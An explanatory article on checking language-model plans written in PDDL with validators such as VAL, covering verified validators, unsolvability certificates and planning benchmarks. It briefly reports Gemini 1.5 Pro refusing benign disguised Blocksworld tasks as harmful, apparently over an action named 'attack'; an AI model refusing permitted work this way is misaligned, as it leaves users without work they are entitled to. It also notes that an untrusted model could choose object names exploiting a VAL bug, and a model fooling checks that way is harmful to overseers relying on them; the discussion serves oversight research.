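# Language-Model Plans Written in Formal Planning Languages and Checked by Validators

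## Planning tasks, PDDL and the division between planner and checker

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a given situation to a desired one. Researchers usually describe planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that defines each action by the conditions for taking it and the changes it makes. A program can use this description to check, action by action, whether a proposed plan reaches the goal. The result doesn't depend on whether the plan came from a search algorithm, a person or, increasingly, a large language model.

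*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the strongest language models solved about as many competition planning tasks as the best specialised programs. But a language model's plan is not guaranteed to work, and one that reads well can still fail partway through. The overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for the consequences, would therefore like to rely on the check rather than on the model. How far that is possible depends on a few definitions, which are simple enough to state exactly.

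### States, actions and plans

A planning task consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function γ, an initial state *s*₀ and a goal. γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, defines γ as a partial function, so γ(*s*, *a*) has no value when *a* is impossible in *s*. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ proposed as a way to reach the goal from the initial state. It is executable if the states *s*₁ = γ(*s*₀, *a*₁), *s*₂ = γ(*s*₁, *a*₂) and so on up to *s*ₙ are all defined. It is valid if it is executable and the last state, *s*ₙ, satisfies the goal.

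For a tiny task one could store γ as a table. Larger tasks need something more compact, because *k* facts that can each be true or false give 2ᵏ states. Planning languages therefore treat a state as the set of facts that are true in it. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, give the rule in its current form. An action is applicable in a state that contains all of its positive preconditions and none of its negative ones, and the next state is then

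*s*′ = (*s* \ Eff⁻(*a*)) ∪ Eff⁺(*a*)

Applying an action removes the facts it makes false, then adds the facts it makes true. All other facts stay the same. This convention saves a great deal of writing, but if someone writing a description forgets an effect, that effect never happens in the described world.

### The domain file and the problem file

A committee chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale University produced PDDL in 1998 for the first international planning competition. Until then researchers had no common notation for comparing their programs. In *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition*, McDermott (2000) recalls that PDDL was one result of long discussions about how to run the contest. Five programs took part that June. According to *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, a page from ICAPS, the field's main conference, the entrants left 52 of the 140 problems in the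 first round of the larger track unsolved, though some of the plans they found had more than 100 steps.

PDDL has changed with the planning competitions. Fahiem Bacchus selected a subset for the 2000 contest, and Maria Fox and Derek Long then added numbers and actions with durations, as ICAPS's *PDDL2.1* describes. According to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planning programs support only the STRIPS subset, in which actions simply add and delete facts, or a small extension of it.

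Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote the language's first manual, *PDDL*. They intended the language to express the "physics" of a domain and to give no advice about how to plan. A PDDL description therefore defines what is possible but not how to reach the goal, so a search program, a language model and a checking program can all use the same description. It has two parts, a domain file and a problem file. The domain file holds the domain model, which consists of the types of object, the predicates (the kinds of fact that can be true or false) and the actions. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal of one task. One domain file can be used with any number of problem files.

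Take a hospital ward with two beds. Ann is in bed A, which is clean. Bed B is free but dirty. Staff can clean a bed only while it is free, and they can transfer a patient only into a bed that is free and clean. A transfer leaves the old bed free and dirty. The staff want Ann in bed B, with bed A clean for the next patient. A domain file for the ward could look like this:

```
(define (domain ward)
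  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types patient bed)
  (:predicates (in ?p - patient ?b - bed)
               (is-free ?b - bed)
               (is-clean ?b - bed))

  (:action clean
    :parameters (?b - bed)
    :precondition (is-free ?b)
    :effect (is-clean ?b))

  (:action transfer
    :parameters (?p - patient ?from ?to - bed)
    :precondition (and (in ?p ?from)
                       (is-free ?to) (is-clean ?to))
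    :effect (and (in ?p ?to) (not (in ?p ?from))
                 (is-free ?from) (not (is-free ?to))
                 (not (is-clean ?from)))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables, and `not` inside an effect deletes a fact. With its variables open, `transfer` is an action schema, a pattern for many actions. Putting Ann and the two beds in place of the variables turns it into one particular action. The problem file supplies those names:

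```
(define (problem move-ann)
  (:domain ward)
  (:objects ann - patient
            bed-a bed-b - bed)
  (:init (in ann bed-a) (is-clean bed-a)
         (is-free bed-b))
  (:goal (and (in ann bed-b) (is-clean bed-a))))
```

Bed B counts as dirty, although neither file mentions dirt, because `(is-clean bed-b)` is missing from the initial state and PDDL treats every unlisted fact as false. This rule is called the closed-world assumption. Ghallab and colleagues made it the default, with an option to switch it off. It keeps problem files short, but it makes a false fact indistinguishable from a true fact that somebody forgot to enter.

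### Three plans for Ann

This plan is valid:

```
(clean bed-b)
(transfer ann bed-a bed-b)
(clean bed-a)
```

Applying the rule for the next state, action by action, gives the following sequence.

| Point in the plan | Facts that are true |
|---|---|
| Start | Ann in A, A clean, B free |
| After cleaning B | Ann in A, A clean, B free, B clean |
| After the transfer | Ann in B, B clean, A free |
| After cleaning A | Ann in B, B clean, A free, A clean |

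The last row contains both facts that the goal asks for.

If the plan begins with the transfer, a precondition fails because bed B is not clean at the start. γ then has no value and the plan is not executable, whatever steps follow. A plan that only cleans bed B and then transfers Ann is executable, because both actions are possible when their turn comes, but it is not valid, because it ends with bed A dirty. The difference matters when repairing a plan, since a misplaced step and a missing final step need different corrections.

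The example has six facts (Ann is in A, Ann is in B, A is free, B is free, A is clean, B is clean), which allow 2⁶ = 64 states. Many are absurd, such as Ann lying in both beds at once. PDDL does not rule these out, but as Nau points out, a sensible initial state and properly defined actions prevent a plan from reaching them. Only the four states in the table are reachable from Ann's initial state, and the three-action plan is the shortest valid one.

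The basic language also describes classical planning, which Nau says assumes that every action has exactly one outcome, the agent knows the complete state, and nothing changes except through the agent's actions. A real hospital ward violates all of these assumptions. For example, a nurse from the next corridor may put a new arrival into bed B, or the screen at the desk may show a bed as free when it is not. Nau acknowledges that most real environments do not meet the assumptions, but considers the resulting prediction errors tolerable if they are rare and have no severe consequences, though hospitals can seldom guarantee the second condition.

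### Finding a plan and checking one

A planner is a program that searches for a valid plan, and a validator is a program that checks whether a given plan is valid. Searching is much harder than checking. For example, the same domain file can be used with twenty beds and ten patients, all of them starting in clean beds. The patients can occupy the beds in 20!/10! ways, and each of the ten free beds can be clean or dirty, which makes about 690 trillion reachable states. A good planner avoids examining most of them, but a validator given a plan of thirty actions computes only thirty successive states and then checks whether the last one satisfies the goal.

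Complexity theory confirms that no algorithm can close the gap between finding a plan and checking one in general. According to Nau, deciding whether a plan exists for tasks in a compact notation of this kind is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the description. Even with the domain fixed in advance, the problem remains PSPACE-complete for some domains, and no efficient method is known for problems of that kind. These are worst cases, and Nau adds that average ones are often far easier. A validator's work grows with the length of the plan, so checking takes little computation only when the plan is reasonably short.

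A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists. Soundness alone does not make a planner useful, since a program that never returns a plan is sound. A planner that explores every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on, is both sound and complete, given enough time and memory. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models are neither, so they run every plan through VAL, the most widely used validator, and discard the ones that fail. The model and validator together are sound but not complete, because the validator can reject invalid plans but cannot produce valid ones. If every attempt fails, the overseer still does not know whether the task has a solution.

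### What the overseer still has to trust

Suppose a language model returns a plan of 200 actions for a large ward. The check is no weaker because the overseer may not know how the model arrived at the plan and might not have found it even given a month. Nor does the check depend on the model's motives. A model that was trying to deceive the overseer could not make an invalid plan valid, although it could still choose among the valid ones.

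Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same division of labour on a far larger scale. They want AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees that rest on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Such a guarantee would hold however developers had produced the AI, and even if nobody could interpret its inner workings. It would cover all the relevant effects a system might have, whereas a validator's verdict covers a single plan. Both hold only relative to a description of the world. Anyone relying on a validated plan therefore has to trust the domain model, the goal and the validator instead of the plan's author.

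A plan can be valid in the domain model and still fail in the world if the model is wrong. If the line `(not (is-clean ?from))` is deleted from the ward's `transfer` action, the plan that stops after the transfer becomes valid, although the real bed A is still dirty. The initial state can be wrong too, since it is also a description that somebody wrote. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple estimate of how such errors add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then behaviour that meets its specification in the model for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of one per cent, this lower bound is 97 per cent for Ann's three actions, but only 37 per cent for a plan of a hundred. However, ε is hard to know, and nobody has measured it for a typical hand-written domain file. To the objection that the world is too complicated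 to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, but an explicit assumption helps only if someone reads it and knows the ward well enough to notice what is missing.

The goal may not express what the overseer wants. If the problem file asked only for Ann to be in bed B, a plan with two actions would be enough, and the next patient would get a dirty bed. A goal in basic PDDL also describes only the final state, so anything that must hold during the plan has to be written into the preconditions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents and identified specification as the bottleneck. When language models translate ordinary language into formal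 languages, the result is usually well formed but often means something other than what the person asked for. An overseer who lets the same model write both the plan and the goal is therefore trusting it to state the goal correctly.

A validator may also check less than its users suppose. The 1998 manual came with a solution checker, and Ghallab and colleagues defined a solution as a sequence of actions that is feasible, achieves the goal and, where the task requires it, correctly breaks down certain high-level actions into smaller ones. The first release of the checker did not check the breakdown, so for some tasks a plan could pass without meeting the full definition. They disclosed this in the manual, but an overseer can't count on such disclosure. Unlike domain models and goals, a validator stays the same from task to task, so a careful examination of it is useful every time someone runs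 it.

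## How a validator checks a plan and how far to trust it

A validator for basic PDDL needs little more than a dozen lines of pseudocode. It reads the domain file, the problem file and the plan, then goes through the plan once, keeping only the current state in memory:

```
parse the three files; reject if one is malformed
s := the initial state
for each action a in the plan, in order:
    if the domain file has no action of that name:
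        reject ("unknown action")
    if an argument is undeclared or has the wrong type:
        reject ("bad argument")
    if the preconditions of a do not hold in s:
        reject ("precondition not satisfied")
    s := (s minus the deletions of a) plus the additions of a
if s satisfies the goal: accept
otherwise: reject ("goal not satisfied")
```

The type check matters because, under the closed-world assumption, an object of the wrong type can satisfy a negative precondition. Suppose the ward's `clean` action required only `(not (occupied ?b))`. Then `(clean ann)` would pass the precondition test, because `(occupied ann)` is not among the state's facts. The type check rejects the action because Ann is a patient, not a bed.

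The validator applies deletions before additions, and this order also affects the result. The action `(transfer ann bed-a bed-a)` deletes and then adds both the fact that Ann is in bed A and the fact that bed A is free, so both facts would hold afterwards. The ward's domain file prevents this by requiring the target bed to be free beforehand. Without that precondition, the validator would accept the action.

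### What the validator reports

For the valid plan from the previous section (clean bed B, transfer Ann, clean bed A), the program makes three updates, finds both goal facts in the last state and accepts. If the plan begins with the transfer, the program stops at the first action. VAL would report this failure roughly as follows, judging by the output that *Language Models can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (2024) reproduces:

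```
(transfer ann bed-a bed-b) has an unsatisfied precondition at time 1
(Set (is-clean bed-b) to true)
```

The plan that stops after the transfer runs to its end and fails there:

```
The goal is not satisfied
(Set (is-clean bed-a) to true)
```

The line in brackets is VAL's repair advice. It gives the missing fact but not an action that would make it true, and sometimes no such action exists. In one of the reproduced outputs, a robot tries to place a block on the square where it is standing, but the action requires a neighbouring square, so VAL advises making the square its own neighbour.

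Programs can use a validator's reports as easily as people can. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a planning system that passes every plan to a standard validator. The system then extracts the step number of the failing action, the facts that action lacked and the goals still unmet from the validator's reply.

### Why checking takes less work than finding

In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS without variables. A task takes this form once a program has replaced every action schema with its concrete actions. A validator doesn't search for a plan, so its running time is roughly proportional to the length of the plan it checks.

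Plans can be very long, however. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves *n* disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other *n* − 1 must all be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again. The shortest solution therefore has *T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1 moves, and since *T*(1) = 1, *T*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each added disk roughly doubles the length of the plan but adds little to the problem file. A validator that checks a million actions per second would need about 18 minutes for 30 disks and more than half a million years for 64.

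Such lengths seldom matter for plans that a language model writes out action by action, because the model would reach its length limit long before the plan became too long to validate in time.

### VAL

Organisers of planning competitions needed a validator because they could not check thousands of plans by hand. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe the program they developed for the third competition and then extended for work on space missions. They also saw it as a way to settle what PDDL means, since few people read a formal definition closely but anyone can run a doubtful plan through VAL. They point out that even planners with soundness proofs can be inconsistent with each other, because each proof relies on its author's reading of the language.

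By default, VAL reports only whether the plan passed. A verbose mode lists the failed actions, and VAL can also typeset a report with a step-by-step account, a timeline of the actions and graphs of changing quantities. VAL bases its repair advice on the structure of the failed action's precondition. If the action requires several facts together, the advice lists every missing one. If any one of several facts would be enough, the advice is to achieve at least one of them. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine whose start action has a long precondition and fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. They intended the advice for human planners, who would correct the plan and submit it again. In the worst case, turning the advice into a repair is as hard as planning from scratch.

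### Mistakes in validators and proofs against them

A validator is supposed to be easier to inspect than the system that produced the plan. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, argue that VAL has partly lost this advantage because it implements a complicated language in C++, which is better suited to fast programs than to readable ones. Parts of PDDL are also ambiguous. A file can declare an object's type as `either` of several, for example a cot that is either a bed or a trolley. If an action accepts either a bed or a chair, readers may disagree about whether it accepts the cot, which could be a bed but could also be a trolley.

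VAL also had bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that it could treat two different facts as the same. If an action required `(P OA OB)` and the state contained only `(P O AOB)`, VAL considered the precondition satisfied, apparently because the two are identical without spaces. They used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also rejected some valid plans containing an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition instances. In one transport domain, it accepted 37 plans while two other validators accepted 50.

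For an overseer, a wrongful acceptance is the most serious of these failures because it defeats the purpose of checking. A crash or a wrongful rejection wastes time but lets no bad plan through, as long as the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as a rejection. The wrongful acceptance that Abdulaziz and Lammich found requires unusual object names, which are unlikely in files that a person wrote in good faith. But an untrusted model that writes the problem file also chooses the names. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs to VAL's maintainers and noted that the competition benchmarks had not revealed the wrongful acceptances.

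To address this, they proved a validator correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs down to the axioms. They first defined a valid plan in ordinary mathematical terms such as sets, without regard for speed. The rule for applying an action takes three lines in this form, compared with 75 in VAL, though they caution that the programs support different features. Then they wrote an efficient checker and proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well-formed and the plan is valid by the definition. Isabelle translated the checker into an executable program about as fast as VAL. Readers can therefore learn what the checker does from the short definition, without studying the optimised code.

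They also proved several theorems to test the definition, for instance that a well-typed plan never leads to a state with undeclared objects. Such theorems make an error in the definition less likely but can't rule it out. The proof also doesn't cover the parser, which turns the text files into the structures the checker uses. If the parser dropped a precondition, the checker would check the plan against the wrong task and could accept a plan that violates that precondition.

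Abdulaziz and Koller extended the method to actions with durations and compared their verified validator with VAL on domains from the 2014 competition. The two validators gave the same verdict on every plan. The verified one was consistently slower but never took more than a second, so speed is little reason to give up the proof of correctness. The agreement suggests that VAL is reliable in ordinary use, but the plans came from two planners designed to produce valid ones. The experiment therefore did little to test whether the validators reject invalid plans, which matters more to an overseer than whether they accept valid ones.

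### Durations and changing quantities

When actions take time, a plan must give each one a start time and a duration, and actions can overlap. The validator splits every action into a start event and an end event, sorts all the events by time and updates the state at each one. Between events, it checks the conditions that must hold throughout an action. In Abdulaziz and Koller's example, a lift may move only while its door is closed, so a plan that opens the door mid-ride is invalid.

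Events at the same instant must not interfere. Two events interfere if one adds or deletes a fact that the other requires, or if one adds a fact that the other deletes. Suppose cleaning bed B takes from minute 0 to minute 20 and Ann's transfer starts at minute 20. The plan is invalid because the transfer requires a clean bed at the same instant that the cleaning produces it. Starting the transfer slightly later makes the plan valid, though the gap needed depends on the validator. VAL has a setting for the minimum separation, and if the user sets it too large, VAL rejects plans that are otherwise valid. Abdulaziz and Koller avoided the setting by using exact fractions and accepting any gap greater than zero. Drew McDermott's 2003 commentary on PDDL2.1 called the concept of actions with duration flawed.

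A plan with *n* actions has at most 2*n* events, and at most *n* actions are running at each event, so the work of checking grows at worst with about the square of the plan's length. Finding such a plan can be much harder. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) cites a proof that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists if an action may overlap with another copy of itself and events may be arbitrarily close together. Without such self-overlap, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

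A validator needs only arithmetic to check numbers that change in steps, such as a count of clean sheets. Numbers that change continuously are harder to check. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition that *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 must stay above zero between *t* = 0 and *t* = 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, so checking only the end points would miss that it equals −1 at *t* = 1. The validator has to find out whether the curve crosses zero anywhere in between. In 2003 VAL could guarantee a verdict only if all change was linear, or if it was polynomial and the conditions involved no powers above the square (Howey and Long, 2003, *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*). By 2004 it handled polynomials and some exponential functions, and its developers were experimenting with numerical approximation for the rest. Approximation can give the wrong answer when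 a quantity passes very close to its limit.

*Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) presents PDDL+, an extension that also describes things that happen without anyone choosing them, like a tank overflowing. The plan lists only the chosen actions. According to *Expressive Power of PDDL+*, the validator must work out the other events itself, so a short plan can take a lot of checking.

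### Hierarchies, conditions along the way and uncertain outcomes

Hierarchical planning uses prescribed methods to break a task such as "admit a patient" into smaller ones, and a plan is valid only if its actions result from such a breakdown. If the plan comes with its breakdown, a validator can check each part in turn. If the validator gets only the list of actions, it has to search for a breakdown that fits. This problem is NP-complete in general, so no fast method is known for all cases. An overseer should therefore ask for the breakdown along with the plan.

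PDDL3, a 2005 proposal listed in the online PDDL guide Planning.Wiki, added constraints on the whole course of a plan to the goal for its final state. The ward could require at least one clean bed at all times, and the valid plan for Ann meets this requirement in all four of its states. More complicated constraints are written as formulas in temporal logic, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A validator can check such a formula by going backwards through the states and recording which parts of it hold in each. The work is proportional to the length of the plan times the size of the formula.

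If an action can have several outcomes, a single sequence is not enough, because the staff need to know what to do after each outcome. The plan becomes a tree or a set of rules, and the validator has to follow every branch. Ten actions with two possible outcomes each can lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 final states. When several branches lead to the same situation, the validator needs to examine it only once, so its work is roughly proportional to the number of distinct situations. Plans can also contain loops, such as "clean the bed until it passes inspection". No number of repetitions guarantees success, so the validator checks that the goal remains reachable from every situation the plan can lead to.

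### Showing that no plan exists

When a planner or a language model returns "no solution" instead of a plan, a validator has nothing to check. Rejecting proposed plans, however many, does not prove that every other plan would fail. For the same reason, a validator cannot confirm that a plan is the shortest possible, since that requires proving that no shorter plan exists.

Good planners sometimes wrongly rule out plans that exist. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, tested Madagascar, a well-established planner that translates a task into a logical formula for each maximum plan length. In at least 24 instances, the formula had no solution although a plan within that length existed.

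Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed that planners should back a claim that no plan exists with a certificate that an independent program can check. Their 2018 paper *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* summarises the approach. The certificate describes a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. A plan would have to leave the set to reach a goal, so no plan exists.

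Suppose the ward has run out of disinfectant and the domain file no longer contains the `clean` action. Ann can then never reach bed B, and a suitable certificate is the set of all states in which bed B is dirty and Ann is not in it. The initial state belongs to the set, and no goal state does. The only remaining action, the transfer, cannot lead out of the set because it cannot put Ann into a dirty bed and never makes a bed clean. Two facts describe this set of 16 states, and the checker does not have to list them or know which ones are reachable.

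Every unsolvable classical task has a certificate of this kind. In experiments, Eriksson and colleagues found that the extra work for the planner was tolerable and that checking was feasible in practice. But some certificates will be enormous. As Abdulaziz and Kurz note, if every unsolvable task had a short one, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which hardly anyone believes.

For tasks with durations, Wang and Abdulaziz's system translates the planning task into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. An ordinary search program explores the network and produces a certificate that the goal is unreachable, which a verified checker then examines. They proved in Isabelle that if the task has a valid plan, the network can reach its goal, so an accepted certificate rules out every valid plan. The network may also reach the goal when no valid plan exists,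 because the translation tests some numerical conditions only at the beginning and end of an action. The system can therefore fail to identify some unsolvable tasks.

Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 99 per cent of the 15,800 lines of this proof that extend the method to numbers. Isabelle checks these lines as it would check a person's, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Someone still has to read the definitions, because Isabelle cannot check whether they describe the intended kind of planning. The system also relies on an unverified parser and an unverified program that replaces the variables with objects.

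Wang and Abdulaziz tested the system on 397 unsolvable tasks, with a half-hour limit for each. It proved 75 of them unsolvable, while the best unverified program did so for 146. The system gave no verdict on the other 322, usually because it ran out of time or memory. An overseer would have had to decide what to do about those tasks without knowing whether a plan existed.

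## Asking a language model for the whole plan

The simplest way to plan with a language model is to put the domain file and the problem file into a prompt and ask for a plan. The model gets one attempt, without help from a planner. A program then extracts the plan from the reply and passes it to a validator. Researchers have tested language models this way since 2022. For the first two years the models mostly failed, but the best ones now solve about as many tasks as the best planners.

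### From prompt to verdict

Corrêa and colleagues, for example, used a prompt that addresses the model as a highly skilled professor of AI planning and gives it the domain and problem files. The prompt also includes two worked examples from other domains: Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, and Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Each example has a domain file, a problem file and a plan. A checklist then warns against common errors. The model should copy the format of the examples, put the plan between two tags, use only actions from the domain file, with the right number of arguments, and make sure the plan is valid.

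The tags help a program find the plan in a long reply. If the program finds none, the attempt normally counts as a failure, so a model can lose points for formatting alone. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, did not always follow the required format. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) therefore had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite o1-preview's plans in PDDL before checking them. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but the smaller model could correct a mistake or introduce one. The validator checks the rewritten plan, so an overseer should carry out that version.

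In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) had nine models return each action with a reason for choosing it and a statement confirming that the reasoning was correct. The reasons may help someone reading the plan. The confirmation is weak evidence that the reasoning is correct, because it comes from the same model that chose the action.

### Format, examples and room to reason

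The prompt can describe the task in PDDL or in prose. A program produces the prose by filling in a sentence template for every fact and action. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 tasks from Blocksworld, a domain in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 found valid plans for 206 tasks when they were described in prose but only 75 when they were in PDDL. In Logistics, it solved 28 of 200 tasks with either format.

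Plans written in prose are harder to check because a program has to translate them back into PDDL and ordinary words are ambiguous. For example, "A is on B" could be read as true when A is on C and C is on B. Valmeekam and colleagues used PDDL to rule out such readings when they tested o1 on impossible tasks.

Worked examples in the prompt can greatly raise a model's score or lower it, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many examples the model was given. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) put up to several hundred examples into one prompt. On Blocksworld, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 35 per cent with one example to about 48 per cent with 40, but adding more either didn't help or lowered the score. GPT-4 Turbo started near zero and needed 200 examples to reach 43 per cent. Easy examples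 helped the models with hard tasks more than hard examples did. On the 600 Blocksworld tasks, however, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 without any example and only 284 with one.

Asking GPT-4 to write out the state before and after each action, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, raised its Blocksworld score only from 206 to 214. Developers later trained models to reason at length without being told to, which helped more. In Goebel and Zips's tests on 93 competition tasks from five domains, Gemini 2 Flash solved 23.7 per cent and its reasoning version 35.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved from 58.1 to 63.4 per cent in its reasoning mode, but its average time per task rose from 29 to 113 seconds.

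Long reasoning and long plans both take up space in the reply. Goebel and Zips report that the two Gemini models sometimes returned no plan because they had reached their maximum output length. A low limit can make a model look like a worse planner than it is. Corrêa and colleagues used each provider's default limit.

### PlanBench and the early failures

Most of the early evidence comes from PlanBench, a benchmark that researchers at Arizona State University developed in 2022. It has fixed test sets and tools for generating more tasks from the domains of planning competitions. Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, the best model they tested, produced valid plans only about 12 per cent of the time on average across the domains. It did better on Blocksworld, at about 35 per cent, but those 600 tasks are small, with three to five blocks, and need at most 16 actions. When 50 people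 each tried one of these tasks, 39 found a valid plan.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers also checked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans against more lenient versions of the domain. About 39 per cent of the plans still failed with every precondition and deletion removed. Under those rules any action is possible and no fact becomes false, so these plans must have left out actions that the goal required, and reordering their actions would not have fixed them.

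The most influential test was obfuscation. It replaces the names in the two files and leaves the task otherwise unchanged. Applied to the `transfer` action from the hospital ward, it could give this:

```
(:action xq7
  :parameters (?a - t1 ?b ?c - t2)
  :precondition (and (p4 ?a ?b) (p9 ?c) (p2 ?c))
  :effect (and (p4 ?a ?c) (not (p4 ?a ?b))
               (p9 ?b) (not (p9 ?c))
               (not (p2 ?b))))
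```

A planner works on a domain with disguised names as easily as on the original. Drew McDermott introduced such disguises into the 1998 planning competition to make sure the planners did not depend on particular domains. PlanBench's disguised version of Blocksworld, called Mystery Blocksworld, uses misleading names rather than meaningless ones. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and a block on the table becomes a "planet".

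The following table shows the share of the 600 tasks that each system solved without a worked example. The scores come from the 2023 and 2024 studies by Valmeekam and colleagues. The last row is Fast Downward, a widely used planner.

| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% |
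| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score for the disguised tasks because it refused to answer on the grounds that a reply would be harmful. The action called "attack" may have triggered the refusal.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude that language models do not plan but perform "approximate retrieval", reproducing plans that resemble ones in their training data. Changing names should not affect a system that reasons from preconditions and effects, yet models lost nearly all their success without the original names. They add that a model spends a constant amount of time on each token, or word fragment, however hard the question is, and so cannot be reasoning in a principled way. They think the many reports of successful planning often mistook general knowledge about plans for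 plans that someone could carry out. For example, a model can list the parts of a wedding plan without working out how they interfere with each other.

The near-zero scores show that these models depended on familiar names, but the models may have done more than retrieve, since familiar names could also help a system that reasons imperfectly. The 50 people worked only with ordinary names, so nobody knows how far their score of 78 per cent would have fallen if picking up a block had been called "attack". The constant-time argument is also weaker for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, because it can use more computation on harder tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues foresaw this objection and answered that asking for reasoning, or training a model on it, changes the original question.

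### o1 and the limits of its improvement

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, called o1-preview's scores a "quantum improvement", though still far from the maximum. In case the Mystery names were in the training data, they also made a new version of the tasks with random strings as names. o1-preview solved 37.3 per cent of these tasks, while earlier models had solved none or almost none. They described o1 as an approximate reasoner and put it in a new class, the large reasoning model, which left their earlier statements about language models formally intact.

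o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of small Blocksworld tasks but only 23.6 per cent of 110 larger ones, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. It solved 12.7 per cent of 55 tasks in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Returning the validator's errors to the model considerably raised its scores on the larger Blocksworld tasks and on Sokoban.

The group also gave o1-preview 100 small Blocksworld tasks that they had made impossible by adding a contradictory goal. It correctly identified 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a complete but invalid plan for the other 54. When the tasks used random names, it identified only 16 as impossible and wrote complete plans for 79. It also wrongly called 11.5 per cent of the solvable tasks with random names impossible. Earlier models hardly ever made that mistake because they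 hardly ever called any task impossible.

### Frontier models against the best planners

Corrêa and colleagues then tested newer models on much larger tasks. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so that no model could have seen the solutions. Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and LAMA, a well-established planner, solved them with plans of up to 1,194 actions. In Miconic, where a lift takes passengers to their floors, LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 actions. Each model had one attempt at each task, and only plans that passed VAL counted.

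In the revised 2026 version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The strongest planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small, and another set of domains might reverse it. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to Gemini is far too large for the choice of domains to explain, and models released since may well do better.

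The totals do not show how results differed between domains. The models did worse than the planners in Miconic, in Sokoban, and in Rovers, where several planetary vehicles collect samples and send data. In Sokoban, one careless move can make a task unsolvable, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. Long plans may partly explain the results in Rovers and Miconic, but they cannot fully explain them, since the largest Blocksworld tasks also need plans of more than a thousand actions.

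When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with meaningless ones, GPT-5 solved 152 tasks instead of 205, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, down from 245. That kept Gemini close to Scorpion Maidu, which gains nothing from meaningful names. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models merely retrieve similar-looking plans. The model may still have used strategies it already knew, such as putting all the blocks on the table first, because its reasoning traces show that it sometimes recognised the domain despite the new names. Even so, it had to recognise the domain from its preconditions and effects alone, and then keep track of hundreds of facts with meaningless names. To rule out remembered strategies, researchers would have to invent new domains as well as new tasks.

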